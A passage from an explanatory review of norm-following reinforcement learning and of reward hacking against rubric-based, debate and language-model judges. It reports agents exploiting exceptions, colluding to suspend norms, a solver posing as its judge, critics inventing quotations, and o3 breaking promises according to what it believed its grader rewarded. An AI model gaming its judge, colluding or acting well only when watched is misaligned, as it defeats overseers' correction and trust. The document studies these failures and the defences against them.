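If the agent fails to comply with a norm in force, V is −1. The agent can bring V back to 0 by complying, which changes C, or by suspending the norm, which changes D. An agent that learns only from V and its task reward will choose whichever earns more.

### Pac-Man and the orange ghost

In "vegan" Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, although each one is worth 200 points. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) used this ban as an example of a constraint that conflicts with the score. In that version, each dot adds 10 points, winning adds 500 and each step subtracts 1. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only during the 40 frames after he swallows a power pellet.

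Alcaraz discusses a variant from Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues with one exception, which lets Pac-Man eat an orange ghost to protect himself if he is next to it. The designers meant this as a last resort, but Pac-Man has to get next to a ghost before he can eat it, so the exception covers practically every orange ghost in the maze. He loses 1 point per step, so an orange ghost 20 steps away is still worth 180 points, and an agent that maximises its score has good reason to go and stand beside it.

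*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a "vegetarian" version that lets Pac-Man eat the orange ghost, as if it were cheese, but not the blue one. This exception is much harder to abuse than the self-defence exception, because it depends on the ghost's colour, which Pac-Man cannot change, rather than on where he stands.

### The taxi that waited for evening

Alcaraz came across norm avoidance while testing π-NoCCHIO, an architecture for training agents to follow norms. (The π stands for "policy", and the name alludes to Pinocchio.) Its judge contains a model of each stakeholder, called an *avatar*. For a self-driving taxi, the stakeholders might be the taxi company and the police. Training repeats the following steps:

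1. The taxi acts, and a program turns the resulting state into facts, for example that the taxi has stopped on a road in a city.
2. Each avatar derives arguments from these facts. The norm is itself an argument, which other arguments can attack or defend.
3. The judge merges the avatars' arguments into one graph for each norm and works out which arguments survive attack, as in AJAR. If a mutual attack leaves the norm undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders can settle the matter.
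4. If the norm survives and the taxi has not complied with it, the judge sends a violation signal of −1. Otherwise it sends 0.
5. The taxi updates one set of Q-values for its task and another for violations.

Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop briefly for passengers, and this argument suspends the norm. The police avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument, so the norm applies again.

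When choosing an action, the taxi strictly prioritizes avoiding violations over its task, like one of Neufeld's Pac-Man agents. In one of Alcaraz's examples, stopping on the road for a customer has a task value of 100 and driving to the parking space at 70 km/h has a value of 80, but each involves one violation. Driving there at 50 km/h, the speed limit, has a value of 60, and driving at 30 km/h has a value of 40. The taxi therefore drives at 50 km/h. This ranking prevents it from committing a violation to get a higher reward, however large, but does not prevent norm avoidance, because failing to comply with a suspended norm is not a violation.

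Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10-by-10 grid, in runs of at most 60 steps. The taxi received a reward of 100 for delivering a passenger. The penalty per step was normally 1 for driving slowly and 0.5 for driving fast. Norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger stood on the road and another at a parking spot, where picking up was legal but carried a penalty of 5. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop processor.

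| Version | What was different | Result of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The basic task | Return of 77, out of a possible 79 without violations |
| Taxi-B | No cost per step before the pick-up, and a reward of 50 for it (45 at the parking spot) | Return of 140.5, the best possible without violations |
| Taxi-C | A 10% chance that the speed limit applied regardless of exceptions | The taxi complied, even when the limit was forced on |
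| Taxi-D | A map with a shortcut across the pavement | The taxi avoided the shortcut, but a variant that tolerated one violation took it |

The taxi in Taxi-B achieved a perfect record by waiting. The speed limit had an exception for taxis that were running late, and the rules counted a taxi as late if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, which began at step 15. The taxi delayed fetching its passenger until then so that it could drive fast.

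The taxi gained very little by leaving its passenger waiting. Its return of 140.5 is the 145 for picking up and delivering the passenger, minus a penalty of 4.5 for nine fast steps. If it drove fast all the way, the same journey at the legal speed would have incurred a penalty of 9, so the taxi gained about 4.5 points, or 3% of its return. The reward did not discourage this, since waiting carried no penalty until the pick-up.

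If the designers defined lateness by how long the passenger has been waiting, the taxi could leave passengers at the kerb until they had waited long enough to count as late. Alcaraz doubts that writing norms more carefully is a plausible solution, because conceptual flaws such as integer overflow have gone unnoticed many times in computer science.

The feature tested in Taxi-C may be more useful. During training, a program sometimes forces a norm to apply regardless of what the avatars argue, and the agent learns to respond. An operator who noticed taxis waiting for evening could use this feature to withdraw the exception without retraining the taxis. But somebody would have to notice the behavior, and taxis that really were late would lose the exception too.

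### Defining norm avoidance

Alcaraz offers a preliminary definition for reinforcement learning. An act counts as norm avoidance if an exception suspends the norm, the agent does what the norm forbids, and at least one of the following conditions is not met:

- *Outside cause:* something other than the agent suspended the norm, and the agent has no compliant path to its goal.
- *Legitimate path:* the suspension happened on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

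Suppose a self-driving car may use the pavement only when the road is completely blocked, and a lorry has blocked the road, leaving no other route. Alcaraz treats driving on the pavement as the right choice. The case meets the outside-cause condition but not the legitimate-path condition, because the car did not suspend the norm on its way to some other goal. The car therefore counts as avoiding the norm under the definition as worded.

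The definition's wording is probably a slip. One condition excuses an agent when others suspended the norm, and the other excuses an agent that had a good reason for suspending it. Hardly any act could meet both, so almost all use of exceptions counts as norm avoidance under the definition as written. The definition fits Alcaraz's explanation if an act counts as norm avoidance only when *neither* condition holds. The taxi that waited for evening, and not the car, then counts as avoiding the norm.

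### Who suspended the norm?

To apply either condition, a program has to work out whether the agent caused the suspension. Alcaraz's agents learn a further set of Q-values for this, written Q_D. For each action, Q_D estimates how likely the norm is to become suspended, on a scale from 0 (never) to −1 (certainly), if the agent does its best to prevent this afterwards. The agent is responsible for a suspension if it took action *a* in state *s* when some other action *x* was available with

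Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a)

An agent is responsible for the suspension of a norm if it could have done something that made the suspension less likely. If every available action was equally likely to lead to the suspension, the agent had no control over it and is not responsible. The program records a finding of responsibility for the rest of the run, so the agent cannot avoid responsibility by waiting a few steps before it uses the exception.

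Ordinary Q-values add up rewards over time. A norm that stays suspended produces a signal of −1 at every step, so with a sum, an agent that took a longer route would appear to have suspended the norm more and would be judged responsible merely for taking that route. Alcaraz's update rule therefore carries forward the lowest value on the path instead of the sum.

The test requires no information about what the agent was trying to do, so it is easy to compute but very strict. Suppose roadworks block one road to the hospital on 2% of days and a longer road on 1%. A car that takes the shorter road and finds it blocked counts as responsible for the suspension, even though it had nothing to do with the roadworks. So does any taxi carrying a passenger when evening comes, since it could have left the passenger behind. Small errors in the learned Q-values could also make an agent count as responsible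 for things it did not influence.

### Three ways to rank the agent's goals

Alcaraz proposes three remedies, all of which extend the strict ranking of goals in π-NoCCHIO. A goal in this ranking affects the agent's choice only between actions that are equally good on every higher goal.

| Rank | Lex | Lex-C ("compliant") | Lex-O ("opportunist") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid violations | Avoid violations | Avoid violations |
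| 2 | Comply with norms the agent itself suspended | Comply with norms the agent itself suspended | The same, unless it suspended them on a legitimate path |
| 3 | Maximise the task reward | Reach as many goals as possible | Reach as many goals as possible |
| 4 | | Comply with all norms, even suspended ones | Comply with all norms, even suspended ones |
| 5 | | Maximise the task reward | Maximise the task reward |

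Under Lex, an agent gains nothing by bringing about an exception, because it must then behave as if the norm still applied. Lex-C adds a preference for compliance even when someone else suspended the norm, if the agent can still reach its goals. Lex-O also excuses an agent that suspended a norm for a good reason. The excuse applies if the agent was taking the best available path to some goal and could have reached that goal without violations and without using the exception it created.

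Lex requires the least work from designers, because they don't have to list the agent's goals. For the other two, designers must list the goals and provide a way to recognise when the agent has reached each one.

### The blocked road, the smart grid and the late tram

Alcaraz used six small test cases to compare these remedies with a policy that maximises only the task reward. The cases cover the possible combinations of answers to three questions: whether the agent itself suspended the norm, whether it had a compliant alternative, and whether it was also pursuing a second goal.

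Two of the cases involve the car and the blocked road. If there is no detour, all four policies drive on the pavement, which Alcaraz counts as correct. If there is a detour, the car should take it even though it is longer. Lex still uses the pavement, because the car did not cause the blockage, so nothing in Lex's ranking favours the detour, and the pavement has the higher reward. Lex-C and Lex-O take the detour, because both routes reach the goal but only the detour complies with the norm.

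In the smart grid, a norm restricts purchases from the national grid unless a building has consumed less than its optimal amount after drawing on the local supply. A building can trigger this exception by deliberately taking slightly less than it needs from the local supply, which may waste local energy. It can then legally buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. The policy that maximises reward violates the norm without triggering the exception. All three remedies make the building consume what it needs and buy nothing.

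In the other smart-grid case, the building has a good reason to consume less, because it shares energy with its neighbours. Alcaraz thinks it should share the energy and may then buy some to store. Under Lex and Lex-C, the building shares but cannot buy, because it caused its own shortage. Under Lex-O, it can buy, because sharing was a goal in its own right and the building could have shared without buying anything.

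The last two cases concern a self-driving tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. At an ordinary stop, the policy that maximises reward is to wait for extra passengers until the tram is late and then speed. Under all three remedies, the tram leaves on time instead. At a very busy stop, serving the extra passengers is a separate goal, so waiting is justified, but the tram should then keep to the speed limit and make up the time with a shorter stop further on. It does so under all three remedies.

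| Case | Maximum reward | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Blocked road with a detour | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Building that creates its own shortage | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Building that shares with neighbours | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Tram at an ordinary stop | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
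| Tram at a busy stop | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Total right | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The definition is also ambiguous in the case of the busy stop. Waiting is the only way to serve the extra passengers, so the legitimate-path condition seems to hold, and speeding afterwards would not count as avoidance. Yet Alcaraz counts the speeding as wrong. The definition gives that result only if it also requires that the tram have no compliant path to its other goal, arriving on time.

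The perfect score for Lex-O is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Each case has only a handful of states, and the outcome of every action is certain. Alcaraz also designed the cases, chose the right answers and derived the remedies from the same definition, so the tests mainly show that the rankings do what he intended. He acknowledges that even the order of the top two depends on a value judgement. Someone who thinks the generous building should not buy energy would give Lex-C six out of six and Lex-O five.

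Comparing the remedies with a policy that maximises reward also makes them look better than it should, because that policy ignores norms altogether. An agent with π-NoCCHIO's original ranking would be a fairer baseline. From the descriptions, it would probably use the pavement despite the detour, create its own shortage, and speed after waiting at either stop. Alcaraz does not report whether the remedies stop the taxi in Taxi-B from waiting for evening.

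Norm-sensitive agents may be harder to train on larger problems. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, observe that the training methods tend to suit modest state spaces, and Alcaraz lists training π-NoCCHIO with neural networks as future work. Strict rankings are also more demanding when outcomes depend on chance. If one route has a 1.1% risk of a violation and another has 1%, the agent takes the second, however long it is. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance for designers who accept some risk. In one of his examples, the tolerance is 0.3, so the agent prefers an action with a violation value of −0.2 and a task value of 15 to a fully compliant action with a task value of 10. But an agent with a tolerance will commit violations within it whenever they improve its task value.

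### Is norm avoidance a kind of reward gaming?

Alcaraz considers norm avoidance similar to reward gaming but distinct from it, and says the two can occur separately or together. In his account, an agent that games its reward fails at the task its designers intended, while an agent that avoids a norm succeeds at it in a way they didn't expect.

This distinction depends on what the designers' true reward includes. If it covers only delivering passengers, the taxi that waited for evening did nothing wrong. But the designers also wanted taxis to speed only when they were late for a good reason. If the true reward includes that, the taxi raised its proxy return through behaviour that scores lower on the true reward, which is reward gaming as Skalse and colleagues define it. The violation signal was a proxy for respecting the norm's purpose, and the taxi avoided the signal without respecting that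 purpose. It therefore makes sense to treat norm avoidance as a kind of reward gaming in agents trained by reward.

A separate name for norm avoidance is still useful because, as Alcaraz notes, it could also affect agents that do not learn from rewards. People who adopt dogs to get out of a lockdown, for example, have no reward function.

An agent can also game a reward for compliance without bringing about any exception. In an example from Neufeld and colleagues' work on restraining bolts, a simulated merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the original kind of bolt gives the merchant a reward of r for every step without a violation. When bandits attack in a dangerous area, the merchant can fight its way out or keep trying to escape, which never works. Each failed attempt still brings the reward, so the merchant may do best to stay there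 until its injuries end the run.

With a discount factor of 0.9, r must be above about 103 for obeying the norm to be worth more than taking the wood, but below about 60 for going to market to be worth more than staying with the bandits, so no value of r works. The switch from rewards to penalties, described earlier, removes this problem. It would not have helped with the taxi, because the taxi's judge already sent only penalties.

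### Genuine exceptions and pretexts

Two agents can do the same thing for different reasons, as when one tram waits because the platform is crowded and another waits so that it can speed. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues) defines disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguishes justified exceptions from direct violations, civil disobedience and trolling. A norm-avoiding agent tries to pass off its conduct as a justified exception, but its Q-values do not record an intention that anyone could check.

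Alcaraz argues that designers can ask more of machines than legislators can of people. A law against adopting a dog as an excuse to go outside would probably also stop genuine dog lovers from adopting, and people can lie about their motives. Artificial agents have no right to take advantage of an exception, so designers can require them to behave ideally as well as permissibly.

Lex-O uses a list of goals instead of judging intention. Waiting at a busy stop is legitimate because the designers listed serving the extra passengers as a goal. However, an agent could still exploit a loosely defined goal. If any gift to a neighbour meets the goal of sharing, a building could give away one watt-hour, leaving itself just short of what it needs, and then buy energy to store. Designers would have to specify how much sharing is enough to justify a purchase.

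Exceptions also differ in how much of the norm still applies, a difficulty that Alcaraz leaves open. In some cases, such as the pavement and the detour, complying is still better if the agent can. In others, the exception removes the obligation completely. For example, a driver who safely turns right at a red light, under the traffic rule described earlier, has nothing to make up for.

Lex-C and Lex-O treat every exception as a last resort, because they rank compliance with suspended norms above the task reward. A car trained with either would wait for green at every red light, as long as it could still reach its destination. A car trained with Lex would turn at the red light unless its earlier choices had made the exception more likely, but it would also drive on the pavement even when there is a detour. None of the three handles both situations correctly. Designers could label each exception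 as complete or as a last resort, and a readable argument graph would be a natural place for such labels. Alcaraz expects the problem to be hard to solve without more expert knowledge of this kind.

Another question is when an agent should put a norm before its task. Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli point out in *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning* that agents face a dilemma whenever they balance norms against completing a task, not only when two norms conflict. Designers who strictly rank norms and the task resolve all these dilemmas the same way in advance.

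### Agents that suspend norms for one another

All three remedies check whether the agent itself suspended the norm. Alcaraz warns that two or more agents could evade this check by suspending norms for each other.

Suppose two self-driving cars may use the pavement only when the road is blocked. The first car stops in the road, and the second drives past on the pavement. At the next junction they swap roles. Neither car suspended the norm for itself, so the second rank of Lex and Lex-C penalises neither. Lex-C might still make a car take a detour, but if there is none, the car will use the pavement. Someone who inspected only one car would see it react sensibly to an obstacle.

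Agents can learn to suspend a norm for one another without communicating or making an agreement. If they share a team reward, each benefits directly when it does this for another. With separate rewards, a car loses time by blocking the road for another, so it would have to learn that the favour is usually returned. This is harder, but possible if the same cars meet often.

Designers could hold an agent responsible for the norms it suspends for others. The program would then need a Q_D value for every pair of agents and every norm. With 100 cars and three norms, that means 29,700 sets of values in addition to those for each car's own norms. The program would also need to observe all the cars together. A car that stopped in the road to let an ambulance pass would be responsible for everyone who then used the pavement, so the program would again have to tell a good reason from a pretext.

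## Language models as judges, and debate before a judge

The judges described so far work from quantities that a program can look up, such as watt-hours, positions and money balances. No such quantity shows whether a medical answer explains a risk clearly. To train language models on tasks like this, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Another language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Some rubrics are written by experts, such as the physicians who wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Others are generated by programs, including those in RubricHub, a large collection that two of the studies below used for training.

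### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to advising a visit to the doctor, 3 to explaining how to take the temperature, and −4 to recommending aspirin. An answer that only advises the visit earns (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. An empty answer earns 4/12, or about 0.33, for not recommending aspirin.

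Like AJAR's scoring functions, this formula counts merits and faults that people can read, and it lets designers set how much each one matters. But its criteria cannot attack one another, so designers have to write any exception into the wording of a criterion. The larger difference is that a language model decides whether an answer "explains" something, and it may get this wrong. An AJAR judge uses arithmetic to check whether a building consumed more than the average, so anyone with the same data would get the same result.

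A trained model can game a rubric by getting credit for criteria it has not met, or by meeting the criteria with an answer that is bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover. A more accurate judge gives less false credit, but it can't add a missing criterion.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

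| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the medical model was learning was how to get false credit. Its score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the score ended at 0.316. Models with two and four times as many parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

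The judge gave false credit in three ways, each roughly equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as two symptoms when the criterion required three. It credited claims that the answer only implied. It also accepted statements that were on the right topic but were not the specific point required. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

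The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit, because when Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts, the strong training judge did about as well as the panel members. The weak judge scored only about four to six points lower on a 100-point scale of agreement with the experts. But the answers in that comparison came from models that had not trained against any of these judges, so a judge that was nearly as accurate as the others on those answers could still be much easier to exploit.

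Consulting a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it could not serve as a warning.

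### What the rubric leaves out

For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

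| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The make-up of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met more of the criteria for content (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those against errors and unwanted content. LAJIMA's judge for security of supply is an extreme case of this imbalance, since it can give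 a building a favourable verdict but never an unfavourable one.

The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring the proportion of claims that were false. Answers that met more criteria tended to contain more false claims but not a higher proportion of them, though a patient who reads a longer answer still reads more false claims.

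The same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. A better judge also reduced the fall in overall quality, which was more than twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science with the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the obvious remedy of giving more weight to criteria that penalize errors.

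### Planting a bias in the judge

Language models have many biases as judges, such as favoring long or flattering answers, and it is hard to tell which one a trained model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or a phrase of blessing. The researchers could then compare the full reward with the rubric score alone.

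They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with four features on each of two tasks, and it gamed the reward in six of the eight cases. They marked the start of gaming as the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The last column gives the trained model's score on a separate test of instruction following or on HealthBench.

| Task | Feature rewarded | Start of gaming (step) | Test score after training |
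|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| | A set format | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| | Blessings | Did not occur | – |
| Medical answers | None | – | 47.4 |
| | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| | A set format | Did not occur | – |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on medical answers, so the version that learned to praise itself gave worse medical answers than the original.

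The model learned to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. The model took more than 450 steps to exploit it, so a developer who inspected those runs at step 400 would have found nothing wrong. Particular words and blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the model exploited them within 120 steps.

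Wang and colleagues also built a program that searches training logs for the start of gaming, without access to the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it appeared. The best version detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, so the search would probably be harder with an ordinary judge.

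### Leaving out criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, a shortcut that works once earns the same reward at every later training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at each step. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the judge marks them all on the same remaining criteria because training compares them with one another.

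A cheap judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score for the largest model (8 billion parameters) over steps 400 to 600.

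| Subject | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science model's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than using the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

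Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, and the one they repeated suggests that small improvements may be due to chance. The medical model with 4 billion parameters scored 23.2% with the full rubric. With half the criteria left out, it scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another. The first run gives the largest medical improvement in the paper, 3 points, and the second gives none. The 7-point improvement in science is less likely to be due to chance.

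Some rubrics state the same requirement several times. The rubric for a question about rolling a die has one criterion for computing the probability as favourable outcomes over total outcomes, and a second for using the formula "P = favorable/total". If a requirement appears in three criteria, and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups. This raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8 depends on the weaker of the two runs just described.

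Dropout cannot fix a bad criterion. A rubric about an elbow injury in toddlers requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two synonyms for the injury, each used twice. A model can satisfy these criteria without helping a parent. Dropout would also be riskier in an argument graph, where arguments depend on one another. If AJAR left out the argument that a building had hoarded energy, the building would get full credit for giving that energy away.

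### Two debaters and a limited judge

A judge may make fewer mistakes if somebody points out what is wrong with an answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, turned the outcome of a debate into a reward for a program that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program picks one of 25 combinations of doses for a patient described by 44 measurements. Its reward is calculated in four steps:

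1. The program picks a treatment, and a baseline program trained only on the task reward picks another.
2. Two debaters, one for each treatment, take turns to present three of the patient's measurements each.
3. A judge, which is a small neural network, sees only these six measurements and scores how well they support each treatment.
4. The debate reward is 5 if the program's treatment wins, −5 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The full reward is (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × debate reward, where λ is between 0 and 1.

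The judge preferred the treatments chosen by programs trained this way to those chosen by the baseline, and most of these programs did nearly as well as the baseline on estimated patient outcomes.

Debate also made the evidence harder to refute. The judge identified the right treatment 65% of the time from six measurements picked at random, and almost 90% of the time from six picked by a debater arguing for that treatment. Sukovic and Radanovic then trained an opponent to mislead the judge with three measurements of its own. The judge's accuracy fell to 38% if the first debater had trained without an opponent, but stayed at about 85% if it had trained by debating.

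The "right" treatment in these debates was whatever the patient's clinician had prescribed, and no doctor judged any of the debates. The judge learned to tell the prescribed treatment from a randomly chosen alternative, which is easier than choosing between two treatments that a doctor would seriously consider.

### Debate between language models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate on much more capable models at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model gives the feedback instead of people. A solver answers a mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same model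 learns both roles, while the judge stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, while with the judge alone it peaked and then fell even as the reward kept rising. Developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue too long.

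The solver that trained without a critic learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers that trained with a critic did not pick up these habits, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

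In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then improved accuracy, almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic and no reply. The reply did not improve the normal judge's accuracy.

### The critic also games the judge

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe, and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 50 to 150 words, and they think debate training without such restrictions leads to gaming by the critic by default. Even with a limit, critics quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, they invented quotations and put their claims in capitals. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of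 training, because its reward came only from the solver's losses.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. The critic can therefore argue like a determined defence lawyer, whatever the truth. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less comfortable with the word limit, which may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Debate fails if both sides collude to fool the judge, which is a danger with models that are already misaligned.

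Mathematics is a favourable test because each problem has a definite answer that a judge can try to work out itself. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect in questions of value. They also cite experiments by Wells and colleagues on an easier set of problems, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

An argument graph avoids some of these problems. Invented quotations and capital letters would not affect an AJAR judge, because a program checks whether each argument's condition is true. But an AJAR judge can only use objections that its designers wrote in advance, whereas a critic can respond to a trick that nobody foresaw. A critic could propose new arguments for people to check before they enter the graph, but none of these studies tested this combination.

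### Models that side with their grader

A model that behaves well in training may have learned to do what its developers want or whatever it believes will be rewarded. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as the judge rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers.

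Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

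| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. It then kept its word because it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred a finished task.

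A second experiment used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The invented documents now described the grader and another authority, such as users, as having opposite preferences about a harmless point of coding style. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's choice of style shifted towards the grader's preference when they swapped the two preferences. The shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points before this training and 15 after.

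The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so if another model showed no such shift, the reason might be that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

A building in the smart-grid simulator estimates the reward its actions will earn but has no beliefs about its judge. A language model trained with an ethical judge could form such beliefs. If it had learned to please the judge, it might behave well only while it believed that the judge was watching and still rewarded good conduct.

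## Checking whether a judge judges correctly

In the AJAR experiments, the buildings finished with average rewards above 0.9, given by the same judges that had trained them. Such a score shows that an agent can satisfy the judge, but a building that had found a loophole would score just as well. The average could also be high even if one building failed. In the neighbourhood of 101 buildings, if 100 scored 0.95 and one scored 0, the average would still be 0.94.

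### Tests from outside the training loop

To find out whether the judge is right, designers need evidence that training did not shape:

1. *An evaluator that played no part in training.* This could be a person, a stronger model (as in the rubric studies) or a direct measurement, such as the energy a building buys in a day.
2. *Whole episodes as well as averages.* A log of one building's day may reveal hoarding that a yearly average conceals.
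3. *Changed situations.* Designers can move the shortage to another hour, alter prices or replace the neighbours.
4. *A search for exploits.* Designers can train an agent to please the judge while doing as badly as possible on the independent measurement.

The search agent testing the rule that approves of buying at most 100 watt-hours an hour could earn one reward for passing the rule and another for every watt-hour it bought. It would probably soon learn to buy 100 every hour. If a search finds nothing, the judge may still have a flaw that the search missed or that the independent measurement shares.

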